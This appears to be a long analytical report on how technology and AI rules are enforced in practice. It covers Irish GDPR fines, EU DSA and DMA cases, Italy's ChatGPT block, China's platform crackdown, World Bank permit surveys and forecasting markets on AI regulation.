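The earliest entry in the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, an official list last updated in April 2026, is a €75,000 fine on Tusla, the Irish state agency for children and families, in April 2020, almost two years after the GDPR took effect. Ireland's fines totalled €785,000 in 2020, €225 million in 2021, €1.08 billion in 2022 and €1.55 billion in 2023, when the authority fined Meta €1.2 billion. The total fell to €652 million in 2024 and €531 million in 2025, and almost all of the 2025 total came from one fine on TikTok. According to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer*, Ireland has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines.

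The list does not give the date each inquiry began, but the inquiry numbers seem to encode the year and month. For example, the case about Facebook's and Instagram's terms includes the number IN-18-5-5, which fits May 2018. If the numbers do encode dates, ten of the fines on large technology companies came between 19 months and just over six years after the inquiry began, with a median of about three years. People who complained before an inquiry opened waited longer.

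Ireland has collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines, or half of one percent. One 2022 fine on Meta accounts for €17 million of that. Under Irish law a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Companies have appealed against every fine above €17 million, including one on WhatsApp from August 2021. Smaller organisations tend to pay. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) found that only €125,000 of the 2025 fines had been collected, and the official list shows that a Dublin education board paid it.

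Appealing a fine is worth a lot to a company even if it expects to lose, unless a court adds interest to the fine. At 3 percent interest, keeping €1.2 billion during a three-year appeal earns about €108 million, which would pay for a great deal of litigation.

EU legislators have tried to speed up the first part of the process. A regulation, dated December 12, 2025 in the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*, harmonises how authorities handle cross-border complaints. Ordinary investigations should end within 15 months and simple ones within 12, though authorities can extend the deadline for complex cases, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. The limits apply from April 2, 2027, and cover only cases opened or lodged after that date, according to *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, a note by the law firm Matheson.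 The first ordinary deadline will therefore fall in the summer of 2028, ten years after the GDPR took effect. The largest cases are the most likely to qualify for an extension, and the limits don't cover the years a fine spends in the Irish courts.

### Cases in Brussels

EU legislators put the European Commission itself in charge of enforcing two newer laws against the largest companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to users. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars companies known as gatekeepers from using their control of services such as app stores or search engines against competitors.

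The European Commission opened Digital Markets Act cases against Apple, Google and Meta in March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta 13 months later, in April 2025. Telecompaper's *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status* puts Apple's fine at €500 million. Google's cases took 28 months. In July 2026, the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced two fines, one for favouring Google's own services in search results and the other for restricting app developers from pointing users to cheaper offers elsewhere.

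The Commission named the first very large platforms under the DSA, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, in April 2023. It imposed no fine until December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million, two years after opening the case. One reason for the fine, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026), was that X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were genuine. The Commission's log of its DSA cases, updated on November 6, 2026, shows two more fines, both for shopping platforms. The Commission fined Temu €200 million after 19 months and AliExpress €550 million after 28 months.

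The median time to these DSA and DMA fines is a little under two years, against about three for the Irish ones. That gap will probably narrow, because the medians include only finished cases and the slow ones are still open. The European Commission began investigating Facebook and Instagram in April 2024, for example, and did not publish its provisional view until December 3, 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out the view that Meta had not protected users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. Meta can still reply, and the maximum fine is 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

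The X decision came sooner partly because a regulator can check whether a checkmark misleads people or a database works. Judging whether a company has done enough about scams is much harder, and most of the AI Act's duties for model developers require this kind of judgment.

Many other DSA cases were open in late 2026. The Commission sent TikTok preliminary findings in February, July and November, and was also investigating several pornography sites, Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com. It also acted directly on AI products, opening an investigation in January that covers Grok, the chatbot on X, and designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August.

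### What the companies changed

A fine is only one way to change a platform's behaviour. On the day it fined X, the Commission ended a dispute with TikTok without a fine, because TikTok had promised to fix its public database of advertisements. The promises are legally binding, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). X's fine was partly for shortcomings in its own advertisement database. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has challenged the fine in court, with support from the US Justice Department.

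X also agreed to change. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes X's plan to improve search of its advertisements and give eligible researchers free access to public data. The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted it with some clarifications and gave X six months to carry it out. Researchers who wanted X's data when the case opened in December 2023 may have to wait until early 2027.

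Apple took 16 months after its fine to announce new terms for developers who send customers outside the app to pay. During that time, the Commission did not impose the periodic penalties available to it. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a critical post on a legal blog, argues that the new terms still breach the DMA. By its figures, when a customer follows a link and spends €100 on the developer's website, the developer now owes Apple €15, or €10 if it is in Apple's small-business programme. Previously it owed between €7 and €15, depending on the services it used. A spokesperson quoted by 9to5Mac welcomed the terms and said the Commission would monitor how Apple applied them.

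The blog post's main complaint is that the Commission negotiates these outcomes in private. In its decision against Meta, the Commission had found several faults with making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. In December 2025 it accepted Meta's offer of a version with less personalised ads. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) presents this as the first such choice on Meta's networks. Users gained an option, but the Commission published no decision explaining why the offer was enough, so a competitor or consumer group that disagrees has nothing to challenge in court.

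Google began testing changes to its search results before the Commission fined it, and on December 3, 2026, Meta made binding promises about its tools for reporting illegal content, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). In cases like these, much of the change comes from negotiation while a fine is only possible.

The quickest change came after the Commission told TikTok on April 22, 2024, that it intended to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the scheme itself within two days, and the withdrawal became binding that August.

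### Italy and ChatGPT

Europe's data protection authorities could act against a chatbot without an AI law. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On March 20, 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and by the end of the month Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered an emergency block. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

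The Garante's investigation of the underlying conduct took much longer. It fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision of November 2, 2024. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the regulator found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed the people concerned. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that enforcement against generative AI has produced one fine, which did not survive.

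ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law, though the practical result for the Garante was as bad as losing on the merits. OpenAI had no office in the EU when the Garante began, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish company during the investigation, and Ireland then became its lead authority. This change appears to have defeated the Garante's case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes the ruling as evidence of a structural weakness, understandably, since a company under investigation could change its regulator by opening an office in another country.

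The emergency block led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, while the fine has so far cost the company only its legal fees. Blocks are not necessarily the better tool in general, because the Garante imposed this one before it had established most of the facts, and Italian users lost the whole service for a month.

### China's platform crackdown

China's competition law took effect in August 2008, but for years officials rarely applied it to the big internet companies. In a spring 2024 interview with The Wire China, Angela Huyue Zhang said that agencies had left mergers alone, and that competitors such as JD.com had often complained about Alibaba with little result.

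Zhang describes a cycle of leniency, crackdown and relaxation, which arises because Chinese agencies answer to the leadership above them, with few checks from courts or voters. While the leadership wanted internet companies to grow, an agency that was hard on them risked contradicting national policy. When the leadership signalled a change in late 2020, agencies competed to prove their loyalty and extend their powers, so they went too far. Companies rarely resisted, which made overreach easier.

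The change came abruptly in November 2020, when regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which investors had valued at about $320 billion. That December the market regulator began investigating whether Alibaba had forced merchants to sell only on its platform, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That summer the ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York against regulators' advice. The CAC responded with a security review and ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. Before the end of the year, DiDi announced that it would leave the New York exchange.

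A game needs a licence before its publisher can charge players, and the authorities issued no new licences from late July 2021 until April 2022. As with Nvidia's chips, they could stop sales without issuing a refusal, and the games industry had no prosecution to defend itself against.

Zhang points out that the central bank had been tightening its rules on financial technology since 2018, after scandals at other private financial groups, and had reason to fear a collapse at a company of Ant's size. The crackdown was therefore not simply an attack on private business. An agency may thus already be worried during a long quiet period but lack permission to act.

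Regulators then eased the crackdown because it had frightened investors. Zhang says they became cautious, citing the draft video game rules of December 2023. Lawyers had already seen earlier versions, but share prices fell sharply enough to surprise the agency. In Zhang's view, the crackdown did little for consumers. Alibaba and DiDi lost a little market share, new data laws raised costs most for small companies, and few new competitors appeared.

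### Does the three-phase pattern fit AI?

In the same interview, Zhang placed AI "at the very beginning of the cycle" and predicted that regulators would do too little about large AI companies. The early evidence supported this. Officials approved 11 companies' services within two weeks after the 2023 generative AI rules took effect, and Zhang knew of no investigation into their use of data or copyrighted work. Since then, no heavy penalty against a large Chinese AI developer seems to have become public, and the CAC has simplified its filing process.

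Political content doesn't fit the pattern because it never had a lenient phase. Officials tested chatbots on forbidden subjects before launch from the beginning. ByteDance and Alibaba also closed features in 2026 without a crackdown, although the new companion rules probably did not cover those features. They may have remembered 2021. If so, the second cycle will differ from the first because companies now react to the first hint of a change instead of waiting for the penalty.

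A deeper problem is that the pattern is hard to disprove. A lenient year can count as the first phase or the third, a strict one can count as the second, and the theory doesn't specify how long each phase should last. The lenient phase for internet platforms lasted roughly a decade, while AI has had three years under its own rules. The mechanism Zhang describes is more useful than the sequence. It implies that observers should watch for a change in what the leadership wants, after which enforcement will move quickly and overshoot.

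Europe has gone through the first two phases, but enforcement has not clearly relaxed. Ireland's fines fell after 2023, but each year's total depends on one or two cases, and its 2025 fine on TikTok was the country's second largest ever.

### Comparing the timelines

| Law and enforcer | Starting point | First large fine on a technology company | Time from start to fine | Length of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
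| GDPR, Ireland | Law applied, May 2018 | WhatsApp, €225 million, August 2021 | 3 years 3 months | 19 months to 6 years |
| GDPR, Italy | ChatGPT launched, November 2022 | OpenAI, €15 million, November 2024 (annulled 2026) | 1 year 11 months | 19 months |
| DSA, European Commission | First platforms named, April 2023 | X, €120 million, December 2025 | 2 years 7 months | 19 to 28 months |
| DMA, European Commission | Gatekeepers named, September 2023 | Apple, €500 million, April 2025 | 1 year 7 months | 13 to 28 months |
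| Competition law, China | Law applied, August 2008 | Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan, April 2021 | 12 years 8 months | Under 4 months |

China took the longest to start but then finished the fastest, and the two are probably related. European companies can read the case file, answer the findings and appeal, which takes years, and the authority sometimes loses, as in the Rome ruling. Alibaba did not appeal, and enforcement that fast requires a regulator that companies do not dare to resist.

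Five records cannot support much more than this. They are not independent, since the same Commission enforces the DSA and DMA, and Italy's case ended because of the system that had slowed Ireland's. The selection is also biased. People remember the GDPR and the Alibaba fine because enforcement eventually came, while laws that never produce a large fine (New York's may be one) seldom appear in a list like this. The table therefore cannot show what share of weakly enforced laws are later enforced more strictly. That would require following every platform law adopted in some period, including the forgotten ones, for about ten years.

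The table does show that a lack of early fines is poor evidence that enforcement will stay weak. In none of the five rows did a large fine come within twelve months of the starting point. The AI Office fined nobody in its first four months with full powers, but laws that later led to fines in the hundreds of millions began much the same way, so those months don't show whether it will ever fine anyone.

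## Which signs show that a rule will be enforced?

Laws that later led to very large fines went a year or more without any, so fines can't show early on whether officials will enforce a rule. Researchers who study business permits and constitutions have found, across many countries, that the strictness of the text also predicts practice rather badly.

### Official waiting times and real ones

For its Doing Business reports, the World Bank asked one to four lawyers or accountants in each country how long various procedures would take under the regulations as written. They answered for an imaginary typical firm, a domestically owned company with 10 to 50 employees in the country's largest city. For its Enterprise Surveys, the Bank asked managers of real firms how many days had passed between applying for a permit and receiving it.

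*How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared official times for operating permits, construction permits and imports with the times firms reported in more than 100 countries. The median official time for a construction permit was 210 days, but firms reported an average of 59. Firms in the same country also reported very different times. In Ecuador, where starting a business officially took 65 days, the fastest tenth of firms got their operating licence within a day and the slowest tenth took 60 days or more.

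Stricter rules on paper mostly affected firms that were already slow to get permits. Between the country with the shortest official time for a construction permit (77 days) and the one with the longest (601 days), the predicted wait rose by only 2.7 days for a fairly quick firm, at the 25th percentile, but by 130 days for a slow firm, at the 90th percentile. When a country cut its official times, the times that firms reported were as likely to go up as down.

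In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) concluded that where a weak state has strict regulations, researchers should stop thinking of those regulations as rules to follow. They call this a world of "deals", in which the result depends on whom a firm knows, what it pays, or whether it hires a fixer.

The same rule can be enforced loosely for one firm and strictly for another. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), in *Doing business in a deals world*, used 136 national surveys and found that about a third of firms got their construction permit within 15 days, which is probably too fast for anyone to have reviewed the plans. Another third waited more than 45 days, and a noticeable group waited a full year. Speed alone was a poor guide to the quality of the office, since 83 percent of firms in Malaysia and 94 percent in Sudan got a permit within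 15 days.

Kar and colleagues also estimated how the effect of a stricter text varies with state capability, which they scored from roughly 0 to 8 using ratings of corruption control, the rule of law and similar qualities. In one of their regressions, 100 extra official days change the share of firms that get permits quickly by about 7 − 3 × capability percentage points. The share falls by 11 points in a state that scores 6 but rises by 4 points in a state that scores 1, presumably because more firms find a way around the procedure.

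That second result is uncertain because the 7 in the formula is not statistically distinguishable from zero and the regression covers only 98 surveys. The estimate of 3 is more reliable. So there is fairly good evidence that strict rules achieve less in weak states, but the evidence that they backfire there is suggestive at best. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), a study of African firms, similarly found that the gap between official and actual conditions grew with the formal burden.

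These surveys leave out firms that gave up on a permit or built without one, so waits may have been longer and evasion more common than the figures show. Most of the surveyed countries are also poorer than the ones that write AI rules.

### Constitutions that governments ignore

The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg measured a similar gap in constitutional rights in *Sham Constitutions* (2013). *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) describes their method. Law and Versteeg read 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010 and recorded which of 15 rights each one promised. They took ratings of how governments behaved, mostly from a human rights database covering 1981 to 2010, and calculated the share of promised rights that each government upheld. If a constitution promises ten rights, and the government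 fully respects four, half respects two and ignores the rest, the score is (4 + 1) / 10, or 0.5.

In I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), a blog post about the study, Law ranked Sudan as the worst country at keeping its constitutional promises, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst 25, although a local law lecturer had called its constitution "nothing but an illusory law". Law added that countries that promise little do not rank too badly, however they behave. AI developers that write their own safety frameworks are in a similar position, since they choose what to promise.

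Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, studied 96 newly adopted constitutions and found that the quarter with the most rights were followed by human rights scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest. Their explanation resembles Lipsky's account of overloaded officials: a government that cannot fulfil every right can choose which ones to neglect, and can cite one right as its reason for violating another. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the long lists caused the lower scores, because countries do not choose how many rights to include at random.

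The constitutional rights most likely to be respected are those with a built-in advocate, such as the freedom to form a union or a political party or to practise a religion, according to an earlier finding by Chilton and Versteeg that Linos describes in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. Gutmann and colleagues, whose database covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020, found more compliance where the constitution allows the dismissal of a leader who violates it. However, countries that accept such a clause may be the ones that would have complied anyway.

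### Seven candidate signs

If the strictness of a rule's text and the number of promises in it are poor guides to enforcement, an observer needs signs more closely tied to the people who apply the rule.

An authority's budget is a better sign of enforcement than its appointment. Without staff and money, an authority mostly cannot open cases, whatever powers it has on paper.

When standards are ready on time, both the company and the inspector know what counts as a breach. An authority that fines a company before anyone has settled what "adequate" means is likely to lose in court, and late standards give legislators a defensible reason to postpone the rule.

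The constitutional research suggests that a rule is more likely to be enforced if someone outside the government can bring a case. A campaign group, union or competitor can keep a rule enforced after officials lose interest, provided it can find out about breaches.

Governments are also likely to enforce rules more when enforcement does less harm to their own interests. A state that fines a company may lose investment, provoke an ally, or damage an industry it is subsidising.

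An early action against a large firm is a sign that the rule will be enforced, because it ties up the authority's best staff for a long time. Officials who only wanted to look busy would pick a smaller firm.

Changes in a company's spending or products can be a sign that a rule will be enforced, because companies have money at stake and lawyers who talk to the regulator. A company that hires thirty compliance staff or pulls a product probably expects enforcement.

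The cases in New York, Brussels, Beijing and Washington also suggest that a rule is more likely to be enforced if a company must wait for the state's answer before it can sell. Officials can then block the company by doing nothing, whereas they would otherwise have to act to stop it.

### How the signs did

The table judges each sign as it stood around the time the rule started to apply, or was due to.

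| Sign | New York hiring law | EU high-risk rules | EU model rules | Chinese chatbot filing | US chip licences | GDPR in Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority with staff and money | Named, no new money | In few countries | Named, small staff | Named, overloaded | Named, overloaded | Named |
| Standards ready | Yes | No | Three weeks before | No | Yes | Key terms disputed |
| Outsiders can bring a case | They can complain, but see little | They can complain | They can complain | No | No | Yes |
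| Low cost to the government | Probably | No | No | Yes, for political content | Mixed | No |
| Early action against a large firm | No | Not in force | Questions only | No | Not relevant | Only in France |
| Companies changed early | A few | Some | Many signed the code | Yes | Yes, expecting approval | On paper |
| Company must wait for approval | No | Mostly no | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result so far | Softened | Postponed | Hardened for cooperative firms | Hardened | Hardened on numbers, softened on buyers | Slow, then large fines, mostly unpaid |

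Several entries are judgment calls. For instance, Ireland's cost is listed as high because it hosts the European offices of the companies it polices, but nobody has shown that this slowed any particular case.

Whether a rule's standards were ready was the worst guide to whether it would be enforced. New York had the clearest standard in the table, a formula that an auditor can apply with a spreadsheet, but there was almost no enforcement. Chinese officials began testing chatbots before any numerical threshold existed, and the filing requirement became a licence in practice. Late standards did help predict the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, but those rules depended on standards in a way the Chinese filing did not.

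Staff shortages misled too, since the overloaded offices in Beijing and Washington gave companies *less* than the text allowed.

An early enforcement action is some evidence of how the authority that took it will enforce a rule, but much weaker evidence of how other authorities will. In the GDPR's first big case, France fined Google within months, while similar complaints sent to Ireland took years.

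Company spending was a misleading sign in the chip case. Nvidia restarted H200 production, which suggested that a well-informed company expected to sell the chips, but few of the approved chips arrived. Companies can also change their practices to avoid a rule, as Meta did when it rewrote its terms so that it would not have to ask for consent.

The table omits the maximum fine, which news stories usually mention first, because it has little relation to whether a rule is enforced. New York's penalties add up to large sums on paper, while China's filing rule was enforced without a large fine.

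New York's consumer department has had more success enforcing pay rules than the city's hiring software law. Its new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The most likely reason for the difference is that pay leaves records an analyst can add up, whereas a breach of the hiring law depends on how much weight a manager gave to a score. Whether an outsider can check for a breach may therefore matter more than which authority enforces the rule.

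Of the six signs one could have listed without knowing these cases, the best guide was how much enforcement would hurt the government itself. It explains why Chinese officials were strict about political content and relaxed about addictive AI companions, and it fits the EU's postponement. It fits the EU's rules for AI models badly, because Brussels kept them on schedule despite American threats. It is also easy to misuse, because an analyst who already knows that a government did nothing can always find a reason why acting would have hurt it.

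The waiting sign fits every column of the table because it was drawn from those cases, so they cannot also test it. O'Toole made the same complaint about Pressman and Wildavsky. One case outside the table already fits poorly. ByteDance and Alibaba closed their chatbots' companion characters in 2026, although no approval was at stake for those features.

Europe's high-risk rules will provide a fairer test. If assessors are still scarce when the rules take effect, makers of medical devices that need outside approval should find the rules stricter than written, while sellers of hiring software, who mostly assess themselves, should find them looser. If the opposite happens, the waiting sign is probably wrong.

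### How each kind of evidence misleads

Several of the signs depend on data that officials, companies or journalists produce for their own purposes, and each kind of data has different flaws.

Registers usually leave out failures, as China's list of generative AI services does. The World Bank's surveys also miss them, because a firm that never got its permit has no waiting time to report. Other registers include only what somebody chose to disclose. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors found New York City relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's spokesman replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of them, which could mean that agencies reported more honestly, used more tools, or both. A register becomes much more useful if someone compares it with an independent list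 of products on sale.

Total fines are an imperfect sign of enforcement because they can rise with more breaches, more inspectors or, as in Ireland, one enormous case. Totals also change when courts annul fines, as one did with Italy's fine on OpenAI. What authorities collect, and how soon, is a better guide for a company deciding how to behave. In Ireland, they collect a tiny fraction of what they impose.

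**Surveys and alerts from compliance firms** come from people who sell help with compliance. After the state's audit of New York's hiring law, DLA Piper warned in January 2026 that employers "may face a more stringent approach to enforcement". In April *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an online guide for employers and vendors, told anyone treating the law as optional that "2026 is the year that changes". In November WilmerHale told clients to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from the department. WilmerHale's alert covers the whole agency, and the DoorDash case supports it, but by early December no penalty under the hiring law seemed to have become public. These firms may have been right about the risk, but a law firm loses little by warning too often and may lose a client by failing to warn.

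Vendor surveys also have a sampling problem. A software company that emails a questionnaire to its mailing list reaches firms that have already thought about compliance, and asking them whether they are "ready" measures their confidence. By contrast, *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), a summary by the think tank LIRNEasia, describes the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys as nationally representative, with 150 to 360 firms in a smaller economy and 1,200 to 1,800 in a larger one.

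Audits that the regulated company pays for deserve the same suspicion. Kar and colleagues cite Duflo and others' study of environmental audits, in which reported emissions had very little to do with real ones and clustered just below the legal limit. A cluster of results just inside a limit is a good reason to send someone to measure again.

Anonymous reports are often the only evidence about queues and private requests, and without them we would know almost nothing about Beijing's instructions on the H200. But the sources usually have a grievance or want to protect a deal, and ten articles may all repeat one wire story, in which case they count as one report. The best check is to compare the reported figures with numbers a company has to get right, such as Nvidia's quarterly sales, which made the reported stockpile in Hong Kong hard to explain.

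**Expert ratings** look more scientific than they are when the question is vague. Gutmann and colleagues examined expert ratings of how well governments respected their constitutions, and found scores for years when a country had no constitution, such as Algeria before 1962. An "enforcement score" for AI laws would deserve some trust only if its makers published the evidence required for each score.

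### Perhaps few penalties mean that companies comply

A rule that produces few penalties may be working, because when companies obey it, inspectors find nothing to punish. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid is meant to produce few penalties, with most cases ending in conversation. New York's department made a similar argument when it told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

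The argument is right that a count of zero cannot settle the matter, but other evidence can, and some of it is cheap.

The best sign is random inspection that includes companies nobody has complained about. If one covered company in twenty breaks a rule, an inspector who visits 60 of them at random and recognises every breach has only about a 5 percent chance of finding none (0.95 to the power of 60). So a clean result from 60 visits, which even a small office could make, would be good evidence that breaches are rare.

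But the inspector must be able to recognise a breach. In New York, the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches where the department had found one. Taken at face value, the department was catching about one breach in seventeen. An inspector with that detection rate would find no breaches on the same 60 visits about 84 percent of the time, so a clean result would be very weak evidence of compliance.

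To sample, a regulator also needs a list of those the rule covers. The AI Office more or less has one, because few companies train very large models. New York City does not, but its consumer department could ask hiring-software vendors for the names of their New York customers and compare them with the published audits. Many customers would be exempt, but the city would at least know how many employers had decided for themselves that the rule did not cover them.

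Where random inspection is impossible, an observer can check whether the public record shows suspiciously few bad results. New York's published audits contain far fewer low ratios than people in the audit business would expect. Wide compliance could explain this only if those people were badly wrong about their own products.

Comparing one company's conduct in two places also helps. An employer that gives up a tool in New York but keeps it in New Jersey is reacting to the law, while a developer that publishes the same safety report everywhere might have written it even without a legal requirement.

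On this evidence, the comforting explanation is unlikely for New York, at least for employers that had a bad audit to hide. It may still hold for the EU's model rules, where the AI Office has asked questions but the answers are not public.

### The cases are the striking ones

The rules in the table were included because their enforcement was unusual. Researchers wrote about New York's law because they could find hardly any audits, and reporters wrote about the H200 because approved chips did not arrive. A rule that companies obeyed and officials enforced roughly as written would have led to a few law firm alerts and no Reuters investigation. Readers who treat the table as a representative sample would therefore greatly overestimate how often enforcement departs from the text.

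Broader data suggest that the usual gap between rules and practice is real but less dramatic. The World Bank's Business Ready project, which replaced Doing Business, takes the rules from expert questionnaires and actual practice from surveys of firms, according to its *General Methodology*. The World Bank's *Implementation gaps hinder business climate in 50 economies* (2024) reports that nearly all 50 economies in the first edition scored better on their rules than on the public services that help firms to comply. In the second edition, which covered 101 economies, the average score for practice was 10 percent below the average score for rules, according to Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*.

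The two scores measure different things, so 10 percent is not strictly the size of the gap. Averages also hide the variation that Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found between firms in the same country. Still, an average shortfall of that size is much smaller than the gap people remember, between the 210 days a construction permit officially takes and the 59 it really takes.

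## How should a forecaster put numbers on a rule's effect?

Practice usually falls somewhat short of the text, but that alone does not tell a reader what to expect from a particular new rule. Forecasters express such expectations as probabilities, which several websites publish. Metaculus combines estimates submitted by volunteers. On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80 percent. Manifold is a similar market that uses play money. Every question on these sites has written resolution criteria that determine the answer.

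### Four questions about one rule

A forecaster has four separate questions to answer: will the law pass, will it apply on time, will the authority fine anyone, and will companies behave differently? The answer to one is often a poor predictor of the next. The EU's high-risk rules passed but missed their starting date, so nobody can owe a fine under them yet, though some companies had already begun to avoid high-risk products. New York's hiring law started late and has produced no public penalty, but a few employers gave up their automated hiring tools because of it.

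The first question, when a law will pass, is probably the easiest, because legislatures work to a public timetable. PhilippSchoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, asked Metaculus forecasters for a date. The community's last forecast was May 30, 2024, and the answer was May 21. The forecast was only nine days off, but by that spring the date was easier to predict, since the European Parliament had voted and only a formal step remained. Anyone who inferred from that date that the high-risk rules would bind companies from August 2026 would have been wrong by at least sixteen months.

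"Apply" can also mean either that a rule is legally binding or that regulators can enforce it. The duties of AI model developers under the EU AI Act applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A question about whether those duties would apply on time should therefore have resolved Yes, even though no developer could have been fined that day.

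Questions about fines usually concern one law. One example is the Metaculus question *Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?* (skmmcj, 2025). The answer was No, because the European Commission imposed no fine under that law in those three months. But in December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, so a reader who took the No to mean that Brussels was no longer willing to fine American platforms would have been wrong.

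Few forecasting questions are about conduct. One exception is Metaculus' *Will controlled AI chips be smuggled into China* (2024), which listed a dozen countries the chips might pass through. In December 2024 forecasters gave Singapore 89 percent, Malaysia 56 percent and Mexico 12 percent. Such a question is much closer to what an official in Washington wants to know, but it is harder to settle, because smugglers don't publish figures and a country that never inspects cargo may look clean.

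### Right answers that mislead

Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* covers actions against developers of the most capable models in 2026. Traders put the chance at 63 percent in May. A fine, an order to withdraw a model, a formal investigation or a formal request for information counts if an authority announces it publicly. On most readings, the AI Office's August letters, which the EU's technology commissioner confirmed to Euractiv, make the answer Yes. But someone told only that the EU "took enforcement action against a frontier lab" will probably imagine much more than a letter with questions.

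A strict judge could even argue for No, because the Commission did not name the companies it had written to, and the criteria require an action "against a provider". *It's Not on the House*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, describes a Kalshi market on who would perform at the Super Bowl, with more than $47.3 million in trades. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed the lyrics in the halftime show, but she had no microphone and did not audibly sing, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a performance. Terms like "allowed", "in force" and "enforcement action", which are common in AI rules, can cause the same trouble.

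A precisely worded question can also be a poor measure of a rule's effect. In November 2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) gave a 35 percent chance that the Commission would designate a model as posing "systemic risk" by the end of that year. But the AI Act's computing threshold puts a model in that category without any designation, so the question could have resolved No even if every leading developer already owed the extra duties.

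The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered AI chips, cloud computing and model weights in 2025. The consensus forecast fell from 55 percent in May to 10 percent in December. During those months, the licensing backlog held up hundreds of thousands of H20 chips without any new control, so exporters faced tighter restrictions that the question didn't measure.

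Kalshi's contract on whether Nvidia's H200 would reach China before 2027 is the best drafted of these questions. It requires chips to physically arrive in the mainland, confirmed by one of the contract's approved sources. Licences, orders, payments, announcements and delivery to Hong Kong don't count. But a single chip is enough, so the roughly 10,000 that ByteDance received by August would settle the question, even though most of the chips the United States had approved never reached the mainland.

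Market prices also need care. Octagon AI (2026), a website of machine-written market summaries, shows the price jumping from 7 to 79 percent on May 19 and gives 80 percent later that month, though no chip had arrived by then. ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?* (2026) gives 65 percent on June 3 and reports about $5,300 in total trading in the contract up to that day. In a market that small, one person with a few hundred dollars can probably move the price by ten points.

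### Multiplying the steps

For a rule to have an effect, several things usually have to happen in order. If the steps are A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, the probability of the effect is

P(effect) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

The bar means "given that", so each number after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Pressman and Wildavsky made this arithmetic famous. They counted 70 separate agreements that the Oakland jobs project needed. If each had an independent 99 percent chance, the project would get all 70 with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49. At 95 percent each, the probability is about 0.03, and 14 agreements are enough to bring it below one half.

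Many government programmes work, though this calculation, taken literally, implies that almost none should. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials don't give up after one refusal. Suppose each request has a 95 percent chance of approval, and officials can retry a refused request once with the same chance. Each agreement then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05², or 0.9975, and all 70 succeed with probability 0.84 instead of 0.03. Officials can also bundle requests. Ten packages with a 95 percent chance each all pass with probability 0.60, though a package may be harder to pass if it contains something for everyone to dislike. They can get the most influential party to agree first, so that the others follow, or drop the parts of a policy that need the most approvals.

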